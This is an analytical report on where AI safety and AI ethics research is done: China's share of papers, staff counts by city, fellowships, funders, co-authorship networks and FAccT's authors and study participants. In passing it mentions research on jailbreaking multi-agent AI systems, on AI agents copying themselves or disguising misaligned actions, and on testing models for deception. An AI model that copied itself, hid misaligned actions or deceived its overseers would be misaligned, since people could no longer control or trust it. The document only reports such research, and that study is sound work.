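The available evidence only partly supports the claim that even ETO's figure of 12 per cent overstates China's contribution to AI safety research. The argument is that Chinese papers deal with peripheral topics, such as image recognition under noise or the filtering of forbidden content, rather than the problems that most worry safety researchers.

Similar shares of Chinese and American safety articles are highly cited, meaning they are among the most-cited tenth for their year. The share is about 13.5 per cent for China and 13.9 per cent for the United States. Tsinghua is second to Carnegie Mellon in the number of safety articles, with 588 against 646, but first in highly cited ones, with 145 against 126. Highly cited American articles have an average of 235 citations, compared with 172 for Chinese ones. The averages are 366 for Carnegie Mellon and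 163 for Tsinghua.

Chinese output has grown faster, so the typical Chinese paper is newer and has had less time to collect citations, which may explain part of that gap. The averages don't correct for this, but ranking papers within each year does. Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, not how closely it bears on severe harm. In ETO's data, for example, a widely cited method for explaining medical scans counts as a success for safety research.

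Concordia's reports are the better source on topics. In 2024 it found strong Chinese work on robustness, including studies of how to jailbreak systems made up of several AI agents (get them to ignore their safeguards). Chinese researchers who tested models had also begun to look at power-seeking and at chemical and biological misuse, as well as toxic language, bias and content security. Work on interpreting frontier models seemed more limited. This gap matters because interpretability is the largest safety topic at the three conferences, with 657 of the 2,328 papers, or 28 per cent.

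Some more recent Chinese papers address central problems in AI safety. *AI Safety in China #23*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, covers work on the risk that AI agents will copy themselves, and *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers work on agents that disguise misaligned actions. Because Concordia looks for papers of this kind, its examples show that such research exists in China but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

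*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable view. Observers at WAIC, Shanghai's annual AI conference, found that Chinese laboratories treated safety more as a compliance matter than as a research priority. This is compatible with Concordia's findings if the observers mainly meant companies, since 20 of the 28 key research groups Concordia identified are at universities.

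On this evidence, the claim that Chinese researchers ignore the central problems is wrong, but whether a smaller proportion of them work on those problems remains open. The LessWrong post's data could help to settle this. Its classifier scored every safety paper on a seven-point scale for how directly it addresses safety, and adding each paper's country would make it possible to compare Chinese and American scores within the same topic and year.

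## Staff, funders and co-authors in the AI safety field

Chinese institutions took part in 12 per cent of the AI safety articles that ETO counted, but they employ only about 4 per cent of the people in the most detailed headcount of the field. That headcount, Stephen McAleese's Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

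### Where the counted staff work

The post lists nearly 70 technical organisations with an estimated staff for each, but not their locations. If each one goes on the map at its main office, the 604 technical staff fall out like this:

| Main office | Technical staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 270 | 45% |
| United Kingdom | 141 | 23% |
| Rest of the United States | 66 | 11% |
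| Continental Europe | 13 | 2% |
| Canada | 10 | 2% |
| China | 10 | 2% |
| Mostly remote, or hard to place | 94 | 16% |

About two-thirds of the staff are in the Bay Area or the UK, and 120 of the 141 in the UK are in London. The split between the two regions is approximate, because all 30 of Google DeepMind's safety staff are counted in London and all 20 people at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, are counted in California, though both organisations have people in both places.

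The 489 policy and advocacy staff are spread differently. About 30 per cent are in the UK and only 10 to 17 per cent in the Bay Area, depending on how one counts organisations with scattered staff. The largest single entry is the European Union's AI Office in Brussels, with 50 people. Four Chinese organisations, including Concordia AI, have 35 people, or 7 per cent of the total. Governance work has to happen near governments, which probably explains most of the difference.

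### Who is missing from the headcount

McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. This works best for groups that have a website in English and describe their work as AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley objected in the comments that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, not people working on AI safety. The researcher also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that do call their work AI safety, and that CHAI had about 18 technical staff, not 10. McAleese agreed that the post uses staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field.

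The proxy is especially poor for universities. Of the two leading universities in ETO's count, Carnegie Mellon is on the list only through Vincent Conitzer's group of eight, and Tsinghua is not on it at all. The only Chinese entry on the technical list is Yaodong Yang's ten-person group at Peking University. If Concordia AI's 28 key Chinese research groups each had ten people, China would have 280 technical staff instead of 10, and close to a third of the enlarged total. That is surely too high, because many of those researchers also work on other things and a fair count would also add missing American and European groups. But it suggests how much China's 2 per cent depends on which groups were listed. In answer to the question *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese also suspected that safety research had grown faster in universities than in new organisations.

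Some entries are too large. The policy list has 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. Entries can also include staff who are not researchers. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives 40 full-time staff, the same number as McAleese's list, but a research team of 17.

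Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. McAleese put the growth in technical staff at 21 per cent a year, which would mean about 770 by December 2026 if it continued. Other recent estimates use different definitions. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people who work on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would hold some 300 people. McAleese's technical list has only 90 at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. In a June 2026 discussion of the LessWrong post *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, one participant estimated that "a few hundred people" did direct alignment work, while others argued about whether improving the honesty of current products should count.

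The training programmes suggest that the 2025 total is well out of date. According to a review of hiring in the field, posted in April 2026, research fellowships were expected to turn out between 2,000 and 2,500 people that year, about twice the 2025 headcount. Either many of them will end up outside the listed organisations, or the list is much too short.

### How the Bay Area and London became centres

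Both centres started with small institutes that took advanced AI seriously when few academics did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, settled in Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute opened in Oxford in 2005. Companies followed, first DeepMind in London, then OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. Anthropic, MATS, the research group Redwood Research and the shared office Constellation all date from 2021 and are in San Francisco or Berkeley.

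The centre of British AI safety research has moved from Oxford to London. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. In April 2025 GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to King's Cross, where DeepMind also has its headquarters, and it now uses the office partly as a meeting place for visitors. The government had already made London more attractive in November 2023, when it announced what is now the AI Security Institute at the Bletchley summit. The institute has 75 people across McAleese's two lists, more than any other organisation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office, also opened in 2023.

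Training programmes bring new people to these places and keep many of them there. MATS pairs each fellow with a mentor for 12 weeks and pays for housing, meals and travel. It had trained 446 fellows by early 2026. It reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10 per cent have co-founded organisations. One of those organisations is Apollo, whose staff now mentor fellows alongside people from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, GovAI and the AI Security Institute. Fellows who do well can stay on for another six months, and MATS's *Summer 2022* lists the London and Berkeley offices as the usual places to do so.

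MATS admits some people who can't move. The 36 scholars in its 2024 extension worked in London, in Berkeley or remotely. But in a later call for applications, with a September 2026 deadline, MATS preferred fellows who could come to Berkeley or London and allowed remote work only case by case. For summer 2026, London was the fallback for anyone who couldn't get an American visa. American immigration rules may therefore explain some of London's role in the field, though MATS does not say how many fellows used this option.

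Other programmes draw on the same employers. Pivotal Research brings fellows to London for nine weeks, gives them desks at LISA and finds them mentors from organisations including DeepMind, GovAI and the AI Security Institute. Constellation's Astra Fellowship lasts about six months, in person in Berkeley, according to the *Programs Directory*, a personal guide for applicants. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before. It had either 74 or 81 three-month fellows in 2025 (its report gives both numbers), in two London cohorts and one in Washington. About 60 per cent of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish.

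A newcomer in either city can meet a good part of the field in an evening. GovAI's event on the second anniversary of the Bletchley summit had speakers from DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, as well as the minister for AI. This gives newcomers there an advantage over people in Wuhan or São Paulo, because few jobs are advertised widely and employers want people who already know the subject.

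### Where participants live

There is little information about where safety researchers live, as opposed to where their employers are based. MATS (2024) surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent. Its main findings are about careers, with 78 per cent of respondents working on alignment. People who had left the field had less reason to reply, so the figure for all alumni may be lower. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, but only those who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. LinkedIn closed its Chinese service in 2023, so alumni in China are probably among the easiest to miss.

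A 2024 survey of alignment researchers had 124 participants, about 80 per cent of whom had funding for their work. Berg, who helped run it, wrote that respondents were asked about geography but that the write-up made little use of the answers. The only comparison offered was between people in towns and cities and everyone else. Some respondents named their employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood and Constellation but no Chinese institution.

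Larger surveys exist for the communities from which AI safety has recruited. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, a worldwide survey of effective altruists, found that 34.4 per cent of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5 per cent in the UK, 7.0 per cent in Germany and 5.8 per cent in the Netherlands. About 7 per cent lived in low- and middle-income countries. Brazil, India, China and the Philippines made up roughly half of that group, so China's share must have been below 4 per cent. The American share was higher in LessWrong's community census, where 274 of 552 respondents gave the United States as their country, followed by Canada with 39, Germany with 37 and the UK with 34.

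The effective altruists who replied to the survey are much more scattered than the jobs. London had 6.7 per cent of them and the Bay Area 5.7 per cent, compared with 20 and 45 per cent of McAleese's technical staff. Most lived outside the main hubs. Many effective altruists work on global health or animal welfare, so they are not a sample of would-be safety researchers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that interest in the subject is more widely spread than paid work on it. There is also some evidence of people moving to the jobs, as 34 per cent of respondents in the UK came from another country, against 12 per cent in the United States.

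Neither survey is a random sample. Elsey and Moss warn that one energetic local organiser can raise a city's numbers, and they note that most writing about effective altruism is in English. The number of respondents also seems to have fallen by about 40 per cent since 2022. A smaller *Survey of AI safety*, taken at a gathering of invited guests, had a more obvious bias. One commenter described the guests as heavily selected for "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views, apparently expecting forum readers to know what people at those two offices, in Berkeley and Oxford respectively, tend to believe. Another commenter accepted the description as fair for an event about existential risk.

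### Organisations and funders behind the papers

The LessWrong post that classified conference papers also traced the organisations behind the safety papers. Its software searched each paper's first pages and acknowledgements for the names of listed organisations, and a language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, a thank-you or a passing mention. The post assigned each paper with a confirmed link to one primary organisation, the one that presumably led the work.

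| Organisation | Papers as primary organisation |
|---|---|
| MATS | 48 |
| Mila | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 42 |

MATS leads partly because of a rule that credits a fellowship programme even when it appears only in the acknowledgements. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, benefits from a looser rule for organisations that are not companies, which could credit a paper to Mila because one of its members was a co-author or mentor. Mila is still a useful check on the headcount, because it ranks second here and is not on McAleese's list. If every affiliation counts, the companies lead, with 107 papers for DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

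Funding is even more concentrated. The acknowledgements of 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The Long-Term Future Fund, another grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, is credited in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Julian Hazell, a former grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety. A laboratory in Chengdu or Nairobi that these people don't know will have trouble getting money from AI safety funders, though its own government may provide some.

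The share of safety papers with a confirmed link to any of these organisations has roughly halved, from a third in 2019 to 2025 combined (about 450 of some 1,350 papers) to 16 per cent in 2026 (150 of 954), even though the established network publishes more papers every year. The share in 2019 alone was 5 of 9, but nine papers are too few for a baseline.

Some of the fall could be an artefact of the method. The post calls its figures a lower bound, since the search misses credits in an appendix, and a fixed list will miss new organisations. But for the share to have stayed at a third, the search would have to have missed more than half of the linked papers from 2026, and a much smaller proportion in earlier years. More likely, researchers outside the network have taken up the subject, including robustness groups that have moved from image classifiers to chatbots. Such groups don't need a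 safety fellowship or a grant from Open Philanthropy. A paper funded by a general science agency in the US or China would presumably count as unlinked.

About five in six of the 2026 papers therefore come from people who would mostly be missing from a map of safety organisations and funders. If first authors on the 804 unlinked papers were distributed across countries like those at NeurIPS 2025, about 300 of the papers would be Chinese, twice the established network's total.

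### Two studies of co-authorship

Two groups have tried to map the field's network by linking people who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They used keywords to score each paper on a scale from pure ethics to pure safety, and gave each author the average score of their papers. To keep the network dense enough to analyse, they dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 of 20,690 authors.

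Their best-known result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. Among collaborations that involve a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2 per cent. The overall figure is higher than either because each collaboration between the fields counts against both fields but only once overall. The three figures fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out authors with a mixed record, who number 2,328, or 51 per cent of the authors in the network. The divide is therefore real among specialists, who make up about half of the regular authors.

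Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4 per cent when the "safety" and "ethics" labels were shuffled at random. Well-connected people link most academic networks in much the same way. Distance is better evidence that the fields are separate. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

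The study Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 is evidence about whether safety and ethics researchers work together, but not about whether Chinese and American safety researchers do, because it does not sort authors by country. Its choice of venues would also skew any map made from the data. It includes the regional language processing conferences for the Americas and Europe but not the one for the Asia-Pacific region. It does include all the large machine learning conferences, where researchers in China write many of the papers.

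Doctoral students in social science at Columbia University mapped a much smaller set of 200 safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. These papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, about nine different authors per paper, compared with three in Roytburg and Miller's collection. More than 95 per cent of the authors belong to one connected network. Fewer than 10 per cent have worked at more than one kind of institution or changed affiliation between papers, but this group makes up over 60 per cent of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind contribute the most papers, but elite universities are more central because the companies' researchers write mainly with their own colleagues.

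The students chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and checked their choices against four reading lists: LessWrong's own selection of its best posts, recommendations from CHAI in Berkeley, a Harvard syllabus and a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Papers that the same community reads and recommends are likely to have authors who know one another, so the selection method accounts for some of the 95 per cent. A Chinese robustness paper with hundreds of citations would be absent if nobody on those forums had discussed it.

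Readers of the draft made similar objections. One pointed out that MATS alone contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection contains, and that adding the publication lists of similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Fellows often give their university as their affiliation, so universities may look more central than they are. Another noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which is only one paper in the collection. The students agreed that a larger, less selective set would be an important check.

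Their formula for the strength of a tie between two institutions also affects how international papers are counted. The strength is the natural logarithm of one plus the product of the two institutions' author counts. A ten-author paper split evenly between Berkeley and Beijing would produce a tie of ln(1 + 5 × 5), or about 3.3, while one with nine authors in Berkeley and one in Beijing would produce a tie of ln(1 + 9 × 1), or about 2.3. ETO would give China one full credit for either paper.

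## Authors, study participants and guidelines in AI ethics

About half of all papers on AI bias have a first author in the United States, and about 7 per cent have one in China. If bias papers are representative of AI ethics, researchers in China make up an even smaller share of that field than of AI safety. China's share is much higher in other counts, mostly because they include technical work on privacy, security and fairness that appears at general machine learning conferences.

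### Where the authors work

Submissions to FAccT, one of the field's two main conferences, grew by more than a third in two years, from 725 in 2024 to 985 in 2026. The conference accepted 218 papers for its 2025 meeting in Athens (FAccT, 2025) and 325 for its 2026 meeting in Montreal (FAccT, 2026). The organisers sort the 2026 papers by subject but not by country, and nobody seems to have published a recent count of authors by country for FAccT or AIES alone. Such a count would be easy to make for FAccT, because its *List of accepted papers* gives the authors' institutions.

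The closest substitute is *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly in Nepal. The team collected 692 papers on AI bias, going back to 2015, from FAccT's proceedings and five databases, and recorded where their authors worked.

| Subject | Papers | First author in the United States | First author in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fairness | 319 | 58% | 1% |
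| Health | 115 | 45% | 4% |
| Language models, recommender systems and network data | 258 | 38% | 16% |
| All AI bias papers | 692 | 49% | 7% |

"General fairness" covers definitions of fairness and methods for reducing bias that researchers can apply to any use of AI. Only about four of the 319 papers on it have a Chinese first author. Of the 51 Chinese papers in the whole collection, 26 are about language models and 12 are about recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for a user. General fairness papers have the highest median number of citations, 13 compared with 6 for language model papers, though many of the language model papers are too new to have been cited much.

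The collection probably leans towards the United States and Europe. Shrestha and colleagues searched FAccT's proceedings separately and then followed citations from the papers they found, and both steps favour papers from the network around that conference. But the gap between 7 per cent here and China's 37 per cent at NeurIPS 2025 is too large for this bias alone to explain.

Most other countries are at least as well represented in AI ethics as in mainstream machine learning. India has 2.9 per cent of the first authors in the bias collection, compared with 0.5 per cent at NeurIPS 2025, and Britain has 6.8 per cent compared with 4. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) reports a similar pattern in natural language processing, where leading researchers who work on fairness came from more continents than the other leading researchers. Those working on fairness made up a quarter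 of the sample but included everyone from Oceania and one of the only two people from Africa, though two people are too few for a meaningful comparison.

Journal articles on AI ethics are spread more widely across countries than conference papers. Qiu, Cheng and Huang (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, searched Web of Science, a commercial index, and found 6,084 English-language journal articles from 2015 to 2025 that mention both AI and ethics. The United States had 1,033, England 491, China 364 and Germany 353, while Australia, Canada, India, Italy and Spain had between 225 and 274 each. American articles outnumbered Chinese ones by less than three to one, compared with more than six to one among the bias papers.

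One reason is that journals publish work by people in professions that rarely submit papers to computing conferences. *BMJ Open* has the second most articles in the study, 98, after *AI & Society*, and *Cureus*, another medical journal, has the fourth most. Doctors, teachers and lawyers work everywhere, and they can publish in a journal without paying for a flight or applying for a visa.

Another reason is that Qiu and colleagues kept only journal articles, which left out the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, where American authors are strongest. Their search also picked up some articles that have little to do with AI ethics. *BMJ Open* asks authors who describe a planned medical trial to put the heading "Ethics and dissemination" in the abstract, so any such trial that uses AI matches the search. Some of the study's numbers are also inconsistent, since it describes growth from 11 articles in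 2017 to 84 in 2021, far too few for a total of 6,084. The order of the countries is therefore more reliable than their exact shares.

The leading institutions are less widely spread than the authors. The University of London, Oxford and Harvard top the list in Qiu and colleagues' study, and only two of the top 20 entries, in Singapore and Australia, are outside Europe and North America. A separate study of nearly 6,000 AI ethics publications from 1960 to 2024, led by Abdullah Hasan Safir at Cambridge, found the same pattern. According to Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025), 44 of that study's top 50 institutions were in Europe or North America, four in Australia, two in Asia, and none in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa or the Middle East. Such rankings, like the list of the top 50 institutions at ICLR, understate the contribution of countries whose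 researchers are spread across many universities.

### Chinese research on AI ethics

China's position depends more than any other country's on how the field is defined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts papers on "responsible AI" at FAccT, AIES and four general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI). The ratios for AI safety and for NeurIPS as a whole fall between the first and last of its figures below, for 2024 and 2025.

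| What is counted | Chinese papers per American paper |
|---|---|
| General fairness, by first author | 0.02 |
| All AI bias papers, by first author | 0.15 |
| AI ethics articles in journals | 0.35 |
| Responsible AI at six conferences, 2024 | 0.41 |
| AI safety articles (ETO), 2019–2024 | 0.57 |
| All NeurIPS papers, 2025, by first author | 1.19 |
| Responsible AI at six conferences, 2025 | 2.06 |

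The jump in the ratio of Chinese to American papers from 0.41 to 2.06 in one year is suspicious. Stanford HAI gives the United States 788 papers in 2024 and 394 in 2025, exactly half as many, although the total for the six conferences rose by 19 per cent. China went from 322 to 812. A change in how the analysts assigned papers to countries would explain this better than a collapse of American research. China may well have been ahead in 2025, as it was at NeurIPS, but probably not by two to one.

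Even a real Chinese lead in this count would be weak evidence of one at FAccT. The analysts found papers by keyword, and about two-thirds of FAccT's papers matched, or roughly 150 of the 1,521 in the count. Most of the others came from the general conferences. Security and safety was the largest topic, with 641 papers, compared with 462 on fairness and bias. The keywords missed the remaining third of FAccT's papers and nearly half of those at AIES, although both conferences are devoted to the subject. The missing papers probably include a good deal of law, philosophy and social science, in which American and European authors are well represented.

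Chinese technical work is substantial. ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* covers 18 clusters of related articles, about 30,000 articles over five years, on subjects such as privacy, explainability, robustness and gender bias. The United States and China were the most prominent producers. Among the bias papers on language models, Tsinghua is second only to Google by number of author affiliations, and Renmin University in Beijing is among the institutions with the most first authors.

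The Chinese government has also written its own ethics rules. In 2021 a national expert committee published the *Ethical Norms for the New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, which, as Qiu and colleagues note, stress fairness, privacy and security. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. They forbid platforms from using algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices, and require companies that assign work by algorithm, such as food delivery platforms, to protect workers' pay and rest. Since December 2023, universities and companies that do ethically sensitive research have had to set up ethics committees, and outside experts must review some high-risk projects, including algorithms that can sway public opinion. FAccT authors write about many of the same problems, but usually as outside critics of companies and governments.

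Chinese scholars discuss these rules largely in Chinese, so English-only searches miss that work. Qiu and Cheng, law scholars at Zhejiang University, are among those who also publish in English. None of the counts above shows how large the Chinese-language literature is or how critical it is of the rules.

### Whose data the studies use

The best-known figure about geography at FAccT, 84 per cent, describes the people studied, not the authors. It comes from *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), which measured how far the conference relied on participants from WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The study analysed the 128 of the conference's 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 that had human participants, or data about people, from an identifiable country. In 108 of these, or 84 per cent, everyone came from Western countries, and in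 63 per cent everyone was from the United States. Nine papers had only non-Western participants and 11 had both.

Septiandri and colleagues counted a paper with participants in three countries once for each, so the 128 papers produced 228 entries. They then adjusted for population by dividing each country's share of these entries by its share of the world's people. A ratio of 1 means that a country appears in proportion to its population. The United States has 106 entries (46.5 per cent) and about 4.3 per cent of the world's population, so its ratio is 10.85. India has eight entries (3.5 per cent) but almost 18 per cent of the population, so its ratio is 0.20. The measure is erratic for small countries, and Iceland has a ratio of 94 from a single paper.

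A second version of the ratio, based on participants instead of papers, is 21.85 for the United States, which accounts for 93.6 per cent of all participants. This version counts a dataset each time a paper uses it, so a set of 1,000 German credit applicants that appeared in 13 papers contributes 13,000 participants. Septiandri and colleagues chose this rule to show the effect of reusing data, but it means that most of the 17.8 million "participants" are the same records of American residents counted many times.

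Three old datasets account for much of the result. Twenty-three papers used Adult, which comes from American census records; 21 used COMPAS, which covers whether American defendants reoffended; and 13 used German Credit. Of the 128 papers, 90 relied only on existing datasets. Septiandri and colleagues conclude that researchers who ran their own interviews or surveys brought in more variety, and the maps in their paper provide some support for this. However, the two kinds of data showed no statistically significant difference in how Western they were, and only 35 papers relied entirely on newly collected data.

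They also compared FAccT with CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers, where 76 per cent of papers had only Western participants. FAccT was more Western, but a country's wealth, education and democracy correlated less strongly with its place in the ranking there (0.31 to 0.36) than at CHI (0.46 to 0.50). These are correlations between ranks, so the enormous American share does not affect them, since the United States would have the same rank with half as many participants.

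None of this shows where the researchers are, since a paper by a team in Paris that tests an algorithm on COMPAS counts towards the American total. The 128 papers had participants from 50 countries but authors from only 20, so the authors were, if anything, less widely spread. Septiandri and colleagues describe the authors' countries as 65 per cent Western, which must mean 13 of the 20 countries rather than 65 per cent of the authors. In three-quarters of the papers, all the authors were from the same country.

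Nobody seems to have repeated the count for later FAccT meetings. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) applied the method to a conference on social media research. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) criticizes the large share of fairness papers that still use the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) found that papers naming a country or region in the title or abstract mostly named a richer one. That method probably misses many American studies, since authors who use American data often don't mention the country.

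FAccT's topics have since changed. In 2026 the largest group of accepted papers, 115 of 325, was about evaluating AI systems, and researchers who test chatbots have less use for census records. The mix of study participants has probably changed too, though not necessarily towards non-Western countries.

### Universities, companies, charities and regulators

American universities and companies lead the research on general fairness. In Shrestha and colleagues' collection, Google is the most common affiliation among all authors, while Carnegie Mellon is the most common among first authors, followed by Cornell. Google's staff seem to join many projects that academics lead.

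These ties trouble some people in the field. For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues emailed 918 of the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers and asked what was wrong with it. Complaints included a lack of inclusivity and too much industry involvement. Only 60 people replied, and those with a grievance had more reason to reply. None of the 54 who described their politics chose "conservative" or "libertarian".

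Independent organisations do much of the work that companies would be unlikely to pay for. They include the AI Now Institute and Data & Society in New York, AlgorithmWatch in Berlin and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. Foundations support many of them. The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018, and the Distributed AI Research Institute started in 2021 with money from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations, among others. So AI ethics has its own funders, largely separate from those of AI safety, but they too are mostly American and British.

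European law also supports the field by creating work for people who can assess whether a system is fair or lawful. In the business survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 60 per cent of organisations said in 2025 that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, influenced how they handled responsible AI, and 43 per cent named the EU AI Act. The survey covered several regions but not China. It measures what companies pay attention to, so it shows demand for this expertise but not how many researchers it supports. The EU also funds research directly.

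### Ethics guidelines

Governments, companies and charities have published hundreds of documents on how people should build and use AI. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 of them. The United States had produced 21 and the UK 13, together two-fifths of the total. No African or South American country had issued one on its own, although some belonged to international bodies that had. The researchers could include only documents in languages they read, so they would have missed Chinese guidelines that had no translation.

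A larger review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, covered 200 documents from 37 countries. By then a few documents came from Latin America and Africa, but about two-thirds still came from North America and Western Europe.

Counting documents gives a company's web page the same weight as a national standard, and it does not show who follows either. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, counts as one document but covers nearly every country. UNESCO has since offered governments an assessment of how ready they are to put it into practice. According to Stanford HAI, the countries that have started or finished one are mainly in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of South and Southeast Asia, while the United States, China and much of Western Europe have not taken part. The participating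 regions are those that wrote the fewest guidelines, possibly because UNESCO designed the assessment for countries at an early stage of regulation.

### Getting to the conferences

FAccT's organisers have tried to vary its location. dblp's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)* lists meetings in Seoul in 2022, Chicago in 2023, Rio de Janeiro in 2024 and Athens in 2025. Wherever it is held, most attendees still have to find the money to go and often need a visa.

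The conference paid for a study of such problems by Emnet Tafesse, then at Data & Society. For *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, by Tafesse, Young and colleagues, Tafesse attended FAccT, AIES and NeurIPS in 2022, surveyed and interviewed participants and organisers, and returned to FAccT in 2023. The study is about race and ethnicity, mainly as North Americans understand them, so it groups a Black researcher from Seattle with one from Addis Ababa, even though only the latter is likely to need a visa to attend a conference in Chicago.

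Many of the people Tafesse spoke to felt isolated at the conferences, or found that others treated them as spokespeople for everyone of their race. On one panel, the moderator asked the non-white speakers only about race, whatever their expertise. More travel grants would not solve these problems. Conferences also often expected people to pay for travel themselves and wait months to be reimbursed, and some accepted papers too late for authors to get visas. Tafesse and colleagues recommend earlier decisions, host countries with fewer visa barriers, and reviewers who are more open to non-Western scholarship.

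FAccT has acted on at least one of these points. For 2026 it brought its final decisions forward to 15 April, about ten weeks before the meeting, partly to leave time for visas. The organisers admit that the tighter schedule rushed reviewers.

### The dispute over "Global South"

Researchers who write about these gaps usually say that the "Global South" is missing. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, an AIES paper, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) asked 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners what they meant by the term. Some meant a set of regions, others poorer countries, and others places with a colonial past.

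Interviewees raised four objections to the term "Global South". It lumps together countries with very different power and technology. It suggests that these countries are behind in both inventing and regulating AI, and that their people do not understand technology. It also implies that AI always flows from rich countries to poor ones. In *Moving Beyond the Term Global South in AI Ethics and Policy*, Radiya-Dixit adds that the term encourages people to treat American and European regulation as the gold standard.

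Many of the interviewees used the term anyway, because they felt funders and publishers expected it. The sample is small and includes only English speakers, six of them at American institutions, so it can't show how common that pressure is. Radiya-Dixit and Christin advise authors to name the region or community they mean, and to use a specific idea such as caste when they compare communities, as some work on fairness in India already does. They don't propose a replacement term, because it might pick up the same stereotypes.

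Statistics about the Global South also depend on how it is defined. The United Nations definition that Radiya-Dixit and Christin cite includes all of Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea, while *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* includes the whole continent. Both definitions include China and Singapore, so by Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, the Global South would be the world's largest producer of responsible AI papers. But India is not among the ten leading places in that count, and neither is any country in Africa or Latin America.

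## Reports from inside Chinese AI safety research

Paper counts show how much researchers in China publish about AI safety, but not how they see their work or whether anyone in power listens to them. Few English-language sources cover either question, and some of the people behind them have a stake in the answers. Concordia AI, which counts Chinese papers on frontier models, also tests models, hosts conferences and works with some of the institutions it describes. In October 2026 it sent a delegation to brief OpenAI's staff in San Francisco, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (2026). Concordia benefits if foreigners think Chinese safety research is worth their attention. But it follows the field more closely than any outsider, and it has published results that reflect badly on Chinese developers.

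*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. It is the best account of how one institution came about, but a good deal has happened since it was published in June 2025. The most detailed description of the researchers comes from Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and talked about the trip in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

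### From scattered interest to 28 groups

In the late 2010s only a small group of Chinese scientists worried about the risks of advanced AI. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two members of a committee that advises the government on AI, wrote an article with colleagues on the dangers of human-level AI and possible countermeasures. They drew on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

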